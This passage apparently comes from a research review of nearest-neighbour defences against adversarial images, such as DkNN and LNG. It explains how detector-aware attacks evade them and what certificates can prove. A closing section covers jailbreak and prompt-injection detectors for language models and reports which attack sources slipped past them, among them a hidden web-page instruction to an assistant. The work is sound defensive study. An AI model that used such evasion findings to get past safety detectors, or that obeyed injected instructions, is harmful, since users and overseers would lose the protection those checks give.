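The web-scale defence, which replaces an image's prediction with predictions for similar images, did worst of the three on an ordinary network. However, the MNIST version had no web-scale database and weighted all neighbours equally, and Sitawarin and Wagner say they cannot conclude that the original would fail on ImageNet.

Dubey and colleagues had already tested the original defence against two attacks they designed. One adds the network's error on the image's neighbours to the attack's objective. The other ignores the label and moves the image's features away from those of its neighbours, so that the search returns different images. When the attacker had the same billion images as the defender, the defence offered only limited robustness.

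They then gave the attacker and the defender 500 million images each and varied how many images the two sets shared. Accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew, but the defence still helped when the overlap was small. The defence therefore depends partly on keeping the database secret. Dubey and colleagues accept that relying on secrecy is insecure in principle, but they argue that few attackers could collect the same hundreds of millions of images.

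### Other ways to imitate the vote

An attacker can also train a network to predict the vote. *AdvKNN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trains a small network to output the share of neighbours in each class, which gives ordinary attacks such as BIM a gradient to follow. Using this network with BIM lowered DkNN's accuracy from 16.80% under standard BIM to 5.97% on MNIST, and from 17.90% to 10.23% on SVHN.

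The attack in *ASK* avoids the cut-off altogether. It finds the nearest stored examples in the correct class and in each other class, then compares the image's average similarity to each group. Averages change smoothly, so they have a useful gradient. The tests used VGG16, a standard image classifier, with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity limit of 8/255. The table shows how often a neighbour vote still gave the right label:

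| Layers with a neighbour search | 2019 smooth attack | *AdvKNN* attack | *ASK* attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% |
| Block 4 | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 54.9% | 54.1% | 41.0% |

Here too, the older attacks made the defence look much stronger than it was. Without the neighbour vote, the same network had 31.65% accuracy under PGD. The vote may therefore have added a few points of robustness, although the two figures come from different attacks.

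Hiding the choice of layers helped only a little. When the attacker targeted both blocks but the defender searched only block 4, accuracy was 37.1%, almost the same as when the attacker knew which block to target.

The images that survived the attack tended to lie deep inside their own class. Before the attack, all 50 nearest neighbours had the correct label for 87% of these images, compared with 23% of the images that the attack defeated. Training can encourage this arrangement. *ASK* also describes a defence that adds the attack's objective to adversarial training. With neighbours taken from block 4, this defence raised accuracy from 36.7% to 43.6%.

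### What credibility still prevents

These accuracy figures ignore DkNN's ability to reject inputs with low credibility. The smallest changes usually gave a wrong label with very low credibility, so Sitawarin and Wagner altered the 2020 attack to continue until nearly all the neighbours belonged to the wrong class. When about 98% of them did, credibility was at least 0.275 and the changes had a mean L2 size of 3.39. Full credibility required all the neighbours to be in the wrong class, which required a change of 4.03, more than twice the 1.75 needed to change the label alone.

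Sitawarin and Wagner describe changes of this size as clearly visible and say the images contain features of the wrong digit. This is the strongest result in DkNN's favour, because Papernot and McDaniel predicted it. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility might be a good filter for L2 attacks on MNIST, but add that a better attack could prove this wrong.

However, an attacker needs only enough credibility to pass the defender's cut-off. A practical cut-off would have to be below 0.9, because about 45% of clean MNIST digits have a credibility lower than that. At a cut-off of 0.1, the necessary change would average at most the 3.39 that produced a credibility of 0.275, and it could be much smaller.

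Li and colleagues also reached a mean credibility of 0.46 with a mean L2 change of 3.0. Many of the images could still have low credibility, so this does not directly contradict the 2020 result. But it suggests that the size of the change needed to reach a given credibility depends on the attack. In one of their tests, a cut-off of 0.5 caught 71% of the adversarial images and rejected 48% of the clean ones.

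All of this evidence on credibility comes from MNIST. On SVHN and traffic signs, more clean images have low credibility, so a defender would have to set the cut-off lower or accept more false alarms.

### LNG's white-box test

Abusnaina and colleagues tested LNG against their white-box attacker, who lacks the detector's parameters. They modified the CW attack to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c × (ℓ(x′) − Σ_j ‖f(x′) − f(a_j)‖)

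The first two terms are the usual ones that keep the change small and produce a wrong label. The new term pushes the input away from the a_j, the stored adversarial examples in its graph, on the theory that a graph with only clean neighbours will look clean. Here f gives the representation at the final hidden layer. The attack rebuilds the graph at every step.

LNG had trained on ordinary CW images. Its AUC hardly changed on two of the three datasets:

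| Dataset | Ordinary CW | White-box CW |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.74% | 84.38% |
| STL-10 | 93.95% | 91.13% |
| ImageNet | 86.05% | 86.49% |

The ImageNet result casts doubt on the attack. An attacker who knows the detector can always use the ordinary attack, so extra knowledge should never make the attack easier to detect. The slight rise in AUC suggests that the new term did not help the attack evade detection on ImageNet.

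The term may target evidence that LNG does not need. With a clean reference set, the graph contains no adversarial neighbours, yet LNG still detected ordinary CW images on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 89.91%. It might therefore detect an attacker's image even if the attacker removed every adversarial neighbour. Moving the image away from adversarial examples also does not necessarily move it towards clean ones, since it could end up far from both.

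A more direct attack would lower the graph classifier's score. The input's representation is the graph's central node, so the score changes smoothly with the input as long as the neighbours stay the same. Rounding the edges to 0 or 1 removes part of the gradient, but the attacker could use the weights LNG computes before rounding. The attacker would also repeat the neighbour search every few steps, as in the 2020 attack on DkNN.

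This attack would normally require the detector's parameters. But the attacker in Abusnaina and colleagues' paper has the training and reference sets and knows the detection steps, so they could train a substitute LNG, find adversarial examples that evade it, and use them against the real detector. The published test doesn't include this substitute attack or an attacker with the real parameters. It also reports only the AUC, not the share of attacks that would go undetected at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

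Carlini and Wagner found that other defences also often appear much more robust than they are when the attack uses the most obvious objective. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, report that only a handful of several hundred proposed defences have held up, because weak attacks often miss existing adversarial examples. They propose a test that slightly modifies the defended network to check whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate the defence.

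### How attackers evaded earlier detectors

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors they examined. Five added no robustness against an attacker with full knowledge, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the ten detectors, by Gong and colleagues, is especially relevant to LNG because it trains a second network to separate clean from adversarial images, much as LNG trains a graph classifier. On MNIST, this detector caught 98% of CW images from an attacker who did not know about it.

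Carlini and Wagner evaded it by treating "adversarial" as one more class. They gave this class a score of

(D + 1) × the classifier's highest score

where D is the detector's output, which is positive for images that it considers adversarial. If the highest ordinary score is 10 and D is 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and wins, so the combined system rejects the image. If D is −0.3, the extra class scores 7 and the ordinary label stands. The standard CW attack can then aim for a chosen wrong label in the combined system, and any image that succeeds has also passed the detector.

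The attack succeeded every time. On MNIST, the mean L2 change was 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the unprotected network. On CIFAR-10, the detector increased the change needed by less than 5%. The same method would apply to LNG once the attacker has a gradient for its score.

LID failed against an even simpler attack. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner fooled it using CW images with a higher confidence setting. The attacker does not have to include LID in the objective.

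### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size ε can build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. This limits how much easier it can be to reject an altered image than to classify it correctly.

For this proof, a detector counts as robust on an image if it accepts the clean version with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The new classifier handles an input in two steps:

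1. It runs the detector. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier uses the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

Suppose the detector is robust to changes of up to 8/255 and an attacker alters a panda image by 4/255. Every image in the search is within 4/255 of the altered image and therefore within 8/255 of the original, so the detector either rejects it or labels it "panda". The search must find at least one image the detector accepts, because the original is within range. The classifier therefore always outputs "panda".

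The argument resembles one about error-correcting codes. If a code can detect a given number of errors, its valid messages must be far enough apart for the receiver to correct half as many.

The theorem can be used to check whether a detector's reported results are plausible. If a detector had 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best result without extra training data was about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Later attacks had completely broken many of these detectors.

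The proof does not depend on how the detector reaches its decision, so it also applies to detectors that use stored examples. But it has several limits.

The classifier is far too slow to use, because step 2 searches exhaustively around the input. A highly robust detector could therefore exist even if no practical classifier were as robust. Tramèr replies that researchers know of no way to gain robustness from slow computation. The evidence suggests that robustness depends more on the amount of training data, and the new classifier needs no more data than the detector.

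Detection also keeps an advantage, since a detector can withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. Tramèr proves the reverse result too, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, again by a slow search. This detector rejects an input if any image within ε/2 would get a different label. It may reject some clean images that the classifier labelled correctly, which can lower its accuracy on clean images.

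Finally, the theorem concerns the worst possible change within a limit. It does not apply to a detector that is claimed only to catch attackers who are unaware of it, and we cannot use it to convert an AUC into a robust accuracy. LNG's 84.38% is an average over images from one attack method, so the theorem neither supports nor refutes it.

### The October 2026 comparison

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares four older kinds of detector with its own, using the same image encoder for all five. Its detector measures how strongly an image matches 70 general text descriptions and how those matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred.

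They generated separate adversarial images for each detector and included the detector in the attack's objective. Besides PGD and CW, they used Flow, an attack that warps the image instead of changing pixel values one by one. These are the AUCs:

| Dataset | Detector | PGD | CW | Flow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | k-nearest neighbours | 73.5% | 70.8% | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | 74.1% | 69.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
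| CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 72.8% | 68.7% | 65.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 68.4% | 66.8% | 61.7% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Text descriptions | 82.4% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 79.3% |
| STL-10 | k-nearest neighbours | 77.6% | 74.9% | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| STL-10 | Mahalanobis distance | 76.8% | 74.1% | 68.6% | 73.2% |
| STL-10 | Kernel density | 78.4% | 76.2% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| STL-10 | LID | 67.0% | 64.8% | 62.7% | 64.8% |
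| STL-10 | Text descriptions | 86.0% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 83.8% |

The k-nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and density detectors scored within about two points of one another on each dataset, so it made little difference here whether a detector stored individual examples or a summary of them. LID was the weakest in every test.

The paper doesn't report how well the four older detectors perform against ordinary attacks in this setup, so we don't know how much detector-aware attacks reduce their performance. The text-description detector had an AUC of 98.9% to 99.9% against ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 with a similar encoder. Its AUC against detector-aware attacks was 16 to 23 points lower.

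These scores might still be too favourable. Vashagh and Razavi-Far say little about how they included each detector in the attack, and attacking a neighbour search or a density estimate can require a different objective from attacking a trained network. If the objective suited some detectors better than others, the ranking would partly reflect the quality of the attacks. They also had an interest in their own detector doing well. The comparison does not include DkNN or LNG, so its neighbour results apply most directly to detectors that measure distance to clean examples.

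## What can be proved about nearest-neighbour defences?

The strongest proofs cover a classifier that gives each input the label of its single nearest stored example, a much simpler system than DkNN or LNG. For this classifier, a defender can calculate a certificate, which is a radius around an input within which no change can alter the label. The calculation becomes much harder with more neighbours, and searching a neural network's representations instead of pixels usually makes this radius smaller.

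### The region around each stored example

In a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, each stored example has a Voronoi cell, the region of points closer to it than to any other stored example. The size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class is therefore the distance from the input to the nearest cell of another class.

A simple lower limit on this distance needs only two measurements. Let a be the distance from the input to the nearest stored example of its own class, and b the distance to the nearest example of any other class. If an attacker moves the input by δ, its distance to each stored example changes by at most δ. The same-class example is then at most a + δ away, and every other-class example is at least b − δ away. The label can't change while a + δ < b − δ, which means

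δ < (b − a) / 2

With a = 1 and b = 4, no change smaller than 1.5 flips the label.

This limit is exact only when the input lies on the line between the two examples. For Euclidean distance, the boundary between their cells is (b² − a²) / 2D away, where D is the distance between the examples. With the same a and b, the result depends on where the examples lie:

| Position of the input | D | Distance to the boundary |
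|---|---|---|
| Between the two examples | 5 | 1.5 |
| Examples at a right angle, seen from the input | 4.12 | 1.82 |
| On the far side of its own-class example | 3 | 2.5 |

Voráček and Hein (2022) prove in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* that a bound based on these boundaries is never worse than (b − a)/2.

A defender can also calculate the exact size of the smallest change that would fool a nearest-neighbour classifier. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) calculate, for each other-class example, the smallest change that would bring the input at least as close to it as to every same-class example, and the smallest of these is the answer. MNIST has about 54,000 other-class examples for each digit, but a quick test eliminates all but two or three. For 100 digits compared pixel by pixel, the smallest successful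 L2 change averaged 1.49, and a fast boundary-based bound averaged 1.37. The simplest bound, (b − a)/2, averaged 0.96 in Sitawarin and Wagner's tests. They used different images, but the gap suggests that this bound misses about a third of the real robustness.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also calculated the nearest-neighbour classifier's exact error rate when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1 (an L-infinity limit). On the MNIST digits, the error rate rose from 3.41% without an attack to 27.06% with one, while a small neural network's rose from 1.07% to 81.68%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, comparing pixels gave an error rate of 23.47% even without an attack, so this method suits only simple images.

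### Why more data may not help

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied classifiers in which the k nearest stored examples vote between two classes. They prove that if k stays fixed and both labels can occur near an input, the smallest change that flips the vote shrinks to zero as the number of stored examples grows.

Suppose 90% of the examples around an input have label A, and k is 3. The chance that three neighbouring examples all have label B is 1 in 1,000. If there are 5,000 separate groups of three nearby, the chance that at least one is all B is 99.3%. An attacker only has to move the input into that group to change its classification to B. As the store grows, such groups appear closer to the input. The classifier can still be accurate, matching the label of a new example about 88% of the time when the best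 possible rate is 90%.

The theorem doesn't apply where only one label is possible. Most handwritten digits have one clear label, so the problem matters more for tasks with noisy labels or overlapping classes.

A large k removes the problem. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that the vote becomes as robust as the best possible classifier if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where n is the number of stored examples and d the number of dimensions. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, this gives

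√(784 × 60,000 × 11.0) ≈ 22,750

That is 38% of the store, and each digit has only about 6,000 examples. Even if the neighbours included every example of the correct digit, about 16,750 of them would show other digits. The full formula also includes an unspecified constant and divides by a margin that shrinks as n grows, so the requirement could be higher. For k to be only 1% of the store, the defender would need about 147 million examples.

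The theorem shows that a k this large is enough, not that it is necessary. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri leave open what happens for values in between, such as the 75 neighbours per layer in DkNN.

### Removing ambiguous examples

Their practical alternative is to use one neighbour and clean up the store:

1. For each stored example, take a vote among a larger group of its neighbours, and ignore the result unless the majority is clear.
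2. Keep the example if its label matches the vote and every stored example within a distance r gets the same result.
3. Put back as many of the other examples as possible without leaving two of opposite classes within r of each other.

In their tests with 2,000 stored examples, the settings imply a vote among 157 neighbours, of which more than 95% had to agree.

The (b − a)/2 bound shows why this helps. Suppose r is 2 and an input lies 0.2 from a remaining example of its own class. Every remaining example of the other class is then more than 1.8 away, so the certificate is at least 0.8. If the input lies 0.9 from its own class, the bound guarantees only 0.1. The method therefore needs stored examples close to most inputs.

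The experiments fit this explanation. The cleaned store did better than the full one on two datasets with few dimensions. On images of the digits 1 and 7, which have 784 dimensions, it did slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones.

### Why exact answers become impractical

With k neighbours, each region corresponds to a set of k stored examples instead of a single one. There are about 10²⁴⁹ possible sets of 75 among 60,000 examples. Many of these sets have no region, but the defender would still need a way to rule them out.

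Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams*, avoid listing all the sets by searching outwards from the input. Adjacent regions differ by one stored example, so crossing a boundary might change the neighbours from A, B and C to A, B and D. Their algorithm, GeoAdEx, works as follows:

1. It measures the distance from the input to each boundary of its region.
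2. It crosses the nearest boundary and measures the boundaries of the new region.
3. It continues with the nearest uncrossed boundary until that boundary leads to a region where the vote gives another label.

GeoAdEx always takes the nearest boundary first, so the distance to the boundary where the search ends is the size of the smallest successful change. If the defender stops the search early, the distance reached so far is still a valid certificate that no smaller change succeeds.

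This exact version is too slow for large stores with many dimensions. A faster version considers only a limited number of nearby examples when looking for adjacent regions, so it can miss some regions and loses both guarantees. On seven datasets, it found changes that were on average 11% smaller than the best rival attack's for k = 3, 8% for k = 5 and 4% for k = 7. It sometimes took about ten times as long as the next-best attack.

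A defender can still calculate a lower limit quickly. With two classes and k = 5, three neighbours decide the vote, so (b − a)/2 remains valid if a and b are the distances to the third-nearest example of each class. Wang, Liu and colleagues use a tighter version based on boundaries. For images of the digits 0 and 8, their certificate fell slightly from 2.27 with one neighbour to 2.18 with nine, while the smallest change their attack found rose from 2.49 to 3.79. The extra neighbours may have made the classifier much more robust, but we can't prove that from the certificate.

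Other proofs concern tampering with the stored examples. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) certifies that a vote's result would not change if the defender removed stored examples that an attacker might have planted. To avoid checking every possible set of removals, its quick test uses only the number of removed examples with each label.

### From representations to pixels

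DkNN and LNG measure distances between representations, but an attacker changes pixels. A certificate for representations applies to pixels only if the defender knows how far a change in the input can move the representation. A network is L-Lipschitz if its output moves at most L times as far as its input. The smallest successful pixel change is then at least

(b − a) / 2L

With a = 1 and b = 4, the certificate is 1.5 if L = 1, but only 0.015 if L = 100.

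In their June 2019 paper, Sitawarin and Wagner applied this idea to an autoencoder whose encoder had L = 1. They trained it to reconstruct MNIST digits and keep different classes apart, then used one nearest neighbour at a chosen layer. The table shows the share of digits that they could certify against L2 changes of two sizes:

| Search space | Clean accuracy | Mean certificate | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
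|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.83% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.01% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second layer | 97.23% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third layer | 97.45% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Final encoder layer | 97.52% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.01% |

The encoder raised accuracy by less than a point, and certificates were smaller at every layer than in pixel space. A network with L = 1 can shrink distances but can't stretch them, so the gap between a and b tends to narrow with depth.

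The certificates are also conservative. When Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the first-layer version, the average successful change was 1.82, about twice the mean certificate. The gap exists partly because the bound is loose and partly because the attack may not find the smallest successful change.

A defender could also use these certificates to detect attacks, by rejecting every input whose certificate is below 0.5. Suppose a clean digit and its altered version both pass, and the change between them is less than 1.0. The image halfway between them is less than 0.5 from each, so all three must have the same label. This is a fast version of Tramèr's conversion of a robust classifier into a detector. With the first-layer search, the detector would protect 80% of digits against any change below 1.0, compared with 35.7% without rejection, but it would also reject 17% to 20% of clean digits.

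### Why ordinary networks give tiny certificates

Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that the usual estimate of L multiplies the constants of all the layers. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the estimate is about one million. A certificate of 1.5 for representations then becomes about 0.0000014 for pixels, thousands of times smaller than one brightness step.

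The product usually overstates L, but computing L exactly is intractable in general, even for a network with two layers. Many ordinary networks are also very sensitive in practice. In one example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 scored the correct class of a CIFAR-10 image 10.2 higher than the next class, but an L2 change of about 0.07 eliminated that lead. A network designed to have a small L had a certificate of about 0.24 for the same image.

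Reducing L doesn't automatically enlarge the certificate. If a defender divides every number in the representation by ten, L, a and b all shrink tenfold, so the certificate stays the same. To get a large certificate, training has to keep the classes far apart relative to L.

### Newer certificates

Recent work often replaces the stored examples with prototypes, a small number of learned examples for each class. The same (b − a)/2 bound applies to them. Voráček and Hein trained prototypes to have large certificates and also used the fact that pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1, which rules out some changes. On MNIST, their L2 guarantees were better than those of neural networks at the time.

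In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) measured distance on CIFAR-10 with LPIPS, which compares a fixed network's representations of images and matches human judgements of similarity fairly well. They report that their classifier was 80.3% accurate on clean images and had a certified accuracy of 40.5%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 71.6% accurate on clean images and 9.8% accurate under attack. However, the certificate limits the change in LPIPS distance, not in pixels.

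Khan and colleagues tried to limit L by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the network if the representation moved too far. On MNIST, their prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy against PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.20, while versions without the penalty almost completely failed. This is a test result rather than a certificate, because the network may still be very sensitive in directions that the random noise did not cover.

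A software error can produce a false certificate even when the theorem is correct. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that let a published certification program certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius. They also warn that a common method for estimating L gives too low a value if it stops early, which makes the certified radii too large.

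### Why the proofs do not cover DkNN or LNG

DkNN's network has no useful limit on L. The (b − a)/2 bound also requires the defender to find the true nearest neighbours, which DkNN's approximate search can miss. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between vectors, and a small shift can rotate a short vector through a large angle, so a proof would also need a minimum length for each representation.

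A certificate for credibility would have to bound how many wrong-class neighbours an attacker could gain across all layers combined. Papernot and McDaniel do not derive such a bound, and their conformal guarantee covers only false alarms on clean inputs.

Randomised smoothing could certify a modified version of DkNN's label. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Brau and colleagues give the certified L2 radius as

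(σ / 2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels, and Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. The method works with any classifier, but the certificate has a small chance of being wrong because the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample. With 1,000 noisy copies of an input, DkNN would also need 1,000 neighbour searches at every layer.

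LNG's score has no Lipschitz constant, because it can jump when one neighbour replaces another or when an edge appears. Even a proof that the score is stable would not help. If LNG provably gave the same answer for every image close to a clean one, it would accept the adversarial images there too. A useful proof would have to show that every nearby image either keeps the correct label or gets rejected. With its rejection rule, Sitawarin and Wagner's classifier has this property because the label and the decision to reject both depend on the same distances, whereas in LNG they come from two separately trained networks.

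## Do stored neighbours help detect attacks on language models?

Stored neighbours can help detect attacks on language models, but results vary widely with the model and the source of the attack. In one test, a detector that compared each input with stored harmless and malicious ones caught all 646 attacks that used images. On another model, the same design missed all 140 attacks from one source. False alarms are also hard to control because harmless prompts vary so much.

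### How these attacks differ from altered images

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is text meant to override the instructions of the application using the model. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to recommend a certain product. Attacks on vision-language models can also be written inside images.

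An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by a single step, but changing text means adding, removing or replacing whole tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) points out that attacks on images often rely on changes nobody can see, while attacks on language models mainly exploit meaning, grammar and context.

Attacks on language models also have no agreed perturbation size. A jailbreak doesn't have to be an altered version of a harmless prompt, so there may be no original to measure from. The certificates for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which rule out any successful change within a given radius, therefore have no obvious equivalent here.

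DkNN's method can't be applied directly to chatbots either, because it checks whether an input's neighbours share the predicted class, and a chatbot outputs text instead of a class. Detectors for language models therefore usually label the stored prompts "benign" or "malicious". These labelled prompts resemble LNG's augmented reference set, except that the malicious prompts aren't altered copies of the benign ones.

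New attack styles also appear constantly. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* that developers usually calibrate defences on a fixed set of known attacks, and that detectors perform worse when new ones arrive.

### From a prompt to a score

A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. To build a neighbour detector, the defender chooses a layer and a token position, runs labelled prompts through the model, and stores the hidden states from that layer and position. Defenders usually choose the last token of the prompt. In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt.

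The main example is RCS, or representational contrastive scoring, which Hua, Li and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025). One version uses Mahalanobis distance. The other, k-nearest contrastive detection (RCS-KCD), uses stored neighbours and works as follows:

1. It runs the prompt through the model and takes the last token's hidden state at one layer.
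2. A small trained network, called a projection, compresses this vector to 256 numbers. Its training groups prompts from the same dataset and pushes the benign and malicious groups apart.
3. It scales the result to length 1.
4. It measures the distance to the 40th-nearest benign prompt and to the 40th-nearest malicious prompt.
5. It subtracts the malicious distance from the benign one, and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold.

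All of this happens before the model starts to answer. Using the 40th neighbour instead of the first makes the score less sensitive to a few odd or mislabelled examples.

Here are four invented prompts:

| Prompt | Distance to benign | Distance to malicious | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Familiar jailbreak | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Harmless prompt on an unfamiliar subject | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.1 |
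| New kind of jailbreak | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

A detector that measured only the distance to benign prompts would give the last two prompts the same score. Comparing the two distances separates them narrowly. The detector would miss the new jailbreak with a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0 would catch it, but a slightly different harmless prompt could then cause a false alarm.

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) presents a simpler design and compares it with RCS-KCD. SALLIE has no trained projection, though it can compress the hidden states with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. At each of several layers, it finds the k nearest stored prompts by cosine similarity, with k between 3 and 11, and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares. Suppose k is 5 and four layers find one, three, four and four malicious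 neighbours. The shares are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.6. At a threshold of 0.65, which SALLIE used for text on one model, this prompt would pass.

SALLIE counts labels across layers, much as DkNN does. Azov and colleagues also tried averaging the hidden states of all the tokens instead of using only the last token's. On text, this version flagged more than 80% of harmless prompts on both models they tested.

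### A test on held-out sources

Azov and colleagues gave both detectors the same store of about 44,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples, which included text and images. They set the thresholds on separate validation data, aiming for false alarms on at most 0.1% of harmless inputs. The test set had 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs.

Most of the attacks came from sources that were not in the store. The exception was the text injections, which came from the same benchmark as some of the stored examples but were not themselves in the store.

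The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed and its false alarm rate on three small vision-language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs accepted, so guessing gives 50%. The RCS-KCD figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Detector | Text jailbreaks missed | Text injections missed | Image jailbreaks missed | Image injections missed | False alarms, text | False alarms, images | Balanced accuracy |
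|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | RCS-KCD | 17% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 32% | 9% | 87.1% |
| Phi-3.5 | SALLIE | 39% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 11% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-3 | RCS-KCD | 31% | 31% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 34% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-3 | SALLIE | 20% | 25% | 24% | 32% | 6% | 0% | 85.4% |
| SmolVLM2 | RCS-KCD | 96% | 89% | 71% | 89% | 7% | 1% | 53.6% |
| SmolVLM2 | SALLIE | 30% | 76% | 100% | 59% | 0.2% | 0% | 67.5% |

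On Phi-3.5, RCS-KCD and SALLIE had nearly the same balanced accuracy. On text, RCS-KCD caught more attacks but also raised far more false alarms. On SmolVLM2, RCS-KCD performed about as well as guessing, and SALLIE missed most attacks. The models differ in design, size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison why one model's hidden states separate attacks better than another's.

Azov and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. F1 is misleading here because it ignores harmless inputs that the detector correctly accepts. A detector that flagged every text in this test would score 0.75. RCS-KCD averaged 0.74 on Gemma-3 text, but its three runs scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.32. The runs differed only in the random seed used to train the projection, so a defender who trained it once could get either a good detector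 or a very poor one.

The comparison has a built-in bias because Azov and colleagues ran the rival method themselves and had an interest in their own method doing well. However, they followed the RCS team's released code and also tried that team's rule for choosing thresholds, which led RCS-KCD to flag about 90% of harmless images on all three models.

### Why the false alarms rose

The thresholds allowed at most 0.1% false alarms on the validation data, yet RCS-KCD flagged 32% of harmless texts on Phi-3.5. In one of its three runs, it flagged 347 of 600. SALLIE's false-alarm rate on Gemma-3 text was 6%, 60 times the limit.

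The choice of validation data probably explains much of this. More than 98% of the harmless validation texts were questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The harmless test texts came from yes-or-no reading questions, general instructions and hotel reviews, so a threshold that suits exam questions may not suit them.

DkNN's conformal guarantee would fail for the same reason, because it requires calibration examples and new inputs to be exchangeable. The problem is likely to be worse for a chatbot than for a digit classifier, since users can write about anything. A defender would need to calibrate on prompts from the application itself and recalibrate when users' habits change.

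Good calibration can help a lot when the hidden states already separate attacks from harmless inputs. Azov and colleagues chose SALLIE's layers, number of neighbours and compression on Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, then reused these settings on a newer model, Gemma-4. They rebuilt the store for Gemma-4 but adjusted only the thresholds. SALLIE caught 623 of 646 image attacks and flagged 3 of 460 harmless images. On text, it caught 609 of 913 attacks and flagged 14 of 600 harmless prompts. A defender who replaces a model may therefore be able to keep the old settings, but would still need to rebuild the store.

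### What the averages hide

On Gemma-3, SALLIE missed 32% of image injections overall. It missed only 1% of the 306 attacks from VPI-Bench, a set of visual injections against agents that operate computers, but missed all 140 from a second source, Astra. Azov and colleagues made the Astra images by printing attack text in a layout that appeared nowhere in the store.

SALLIE caught all 140 on Phi-3.5 with the same stored examples, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failure. On Gemma-3, the version that averaged the hidden states of all the tokens still caught 76%. Gemma-3's hidden states therefore contained the signal, but checking the last token's neighbours didn't detect it at the chosen threshold.

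Storing malicious examples from the same benchmark as the attacks didn't guarantee detection either. SALLIE stored 10,000 of them and still missed 25% of the text injections on Gemma-3 and 32% on Phi-3.5.

The image detectors were similarly uneven. LNG, for example, kept almost all of its AUC on some unseen attacks but fell close to chance on others. A defender can't tell from an average score which new source of attacks will evade detection.

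### Compared with other detectors

Asking another language model to judge each prompt worked better in this test. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small commercial model from 2025, had a balanced accuracy of 93.6% and raised almost no false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 85.1%, about the same as SALLIE on Gemma-3.

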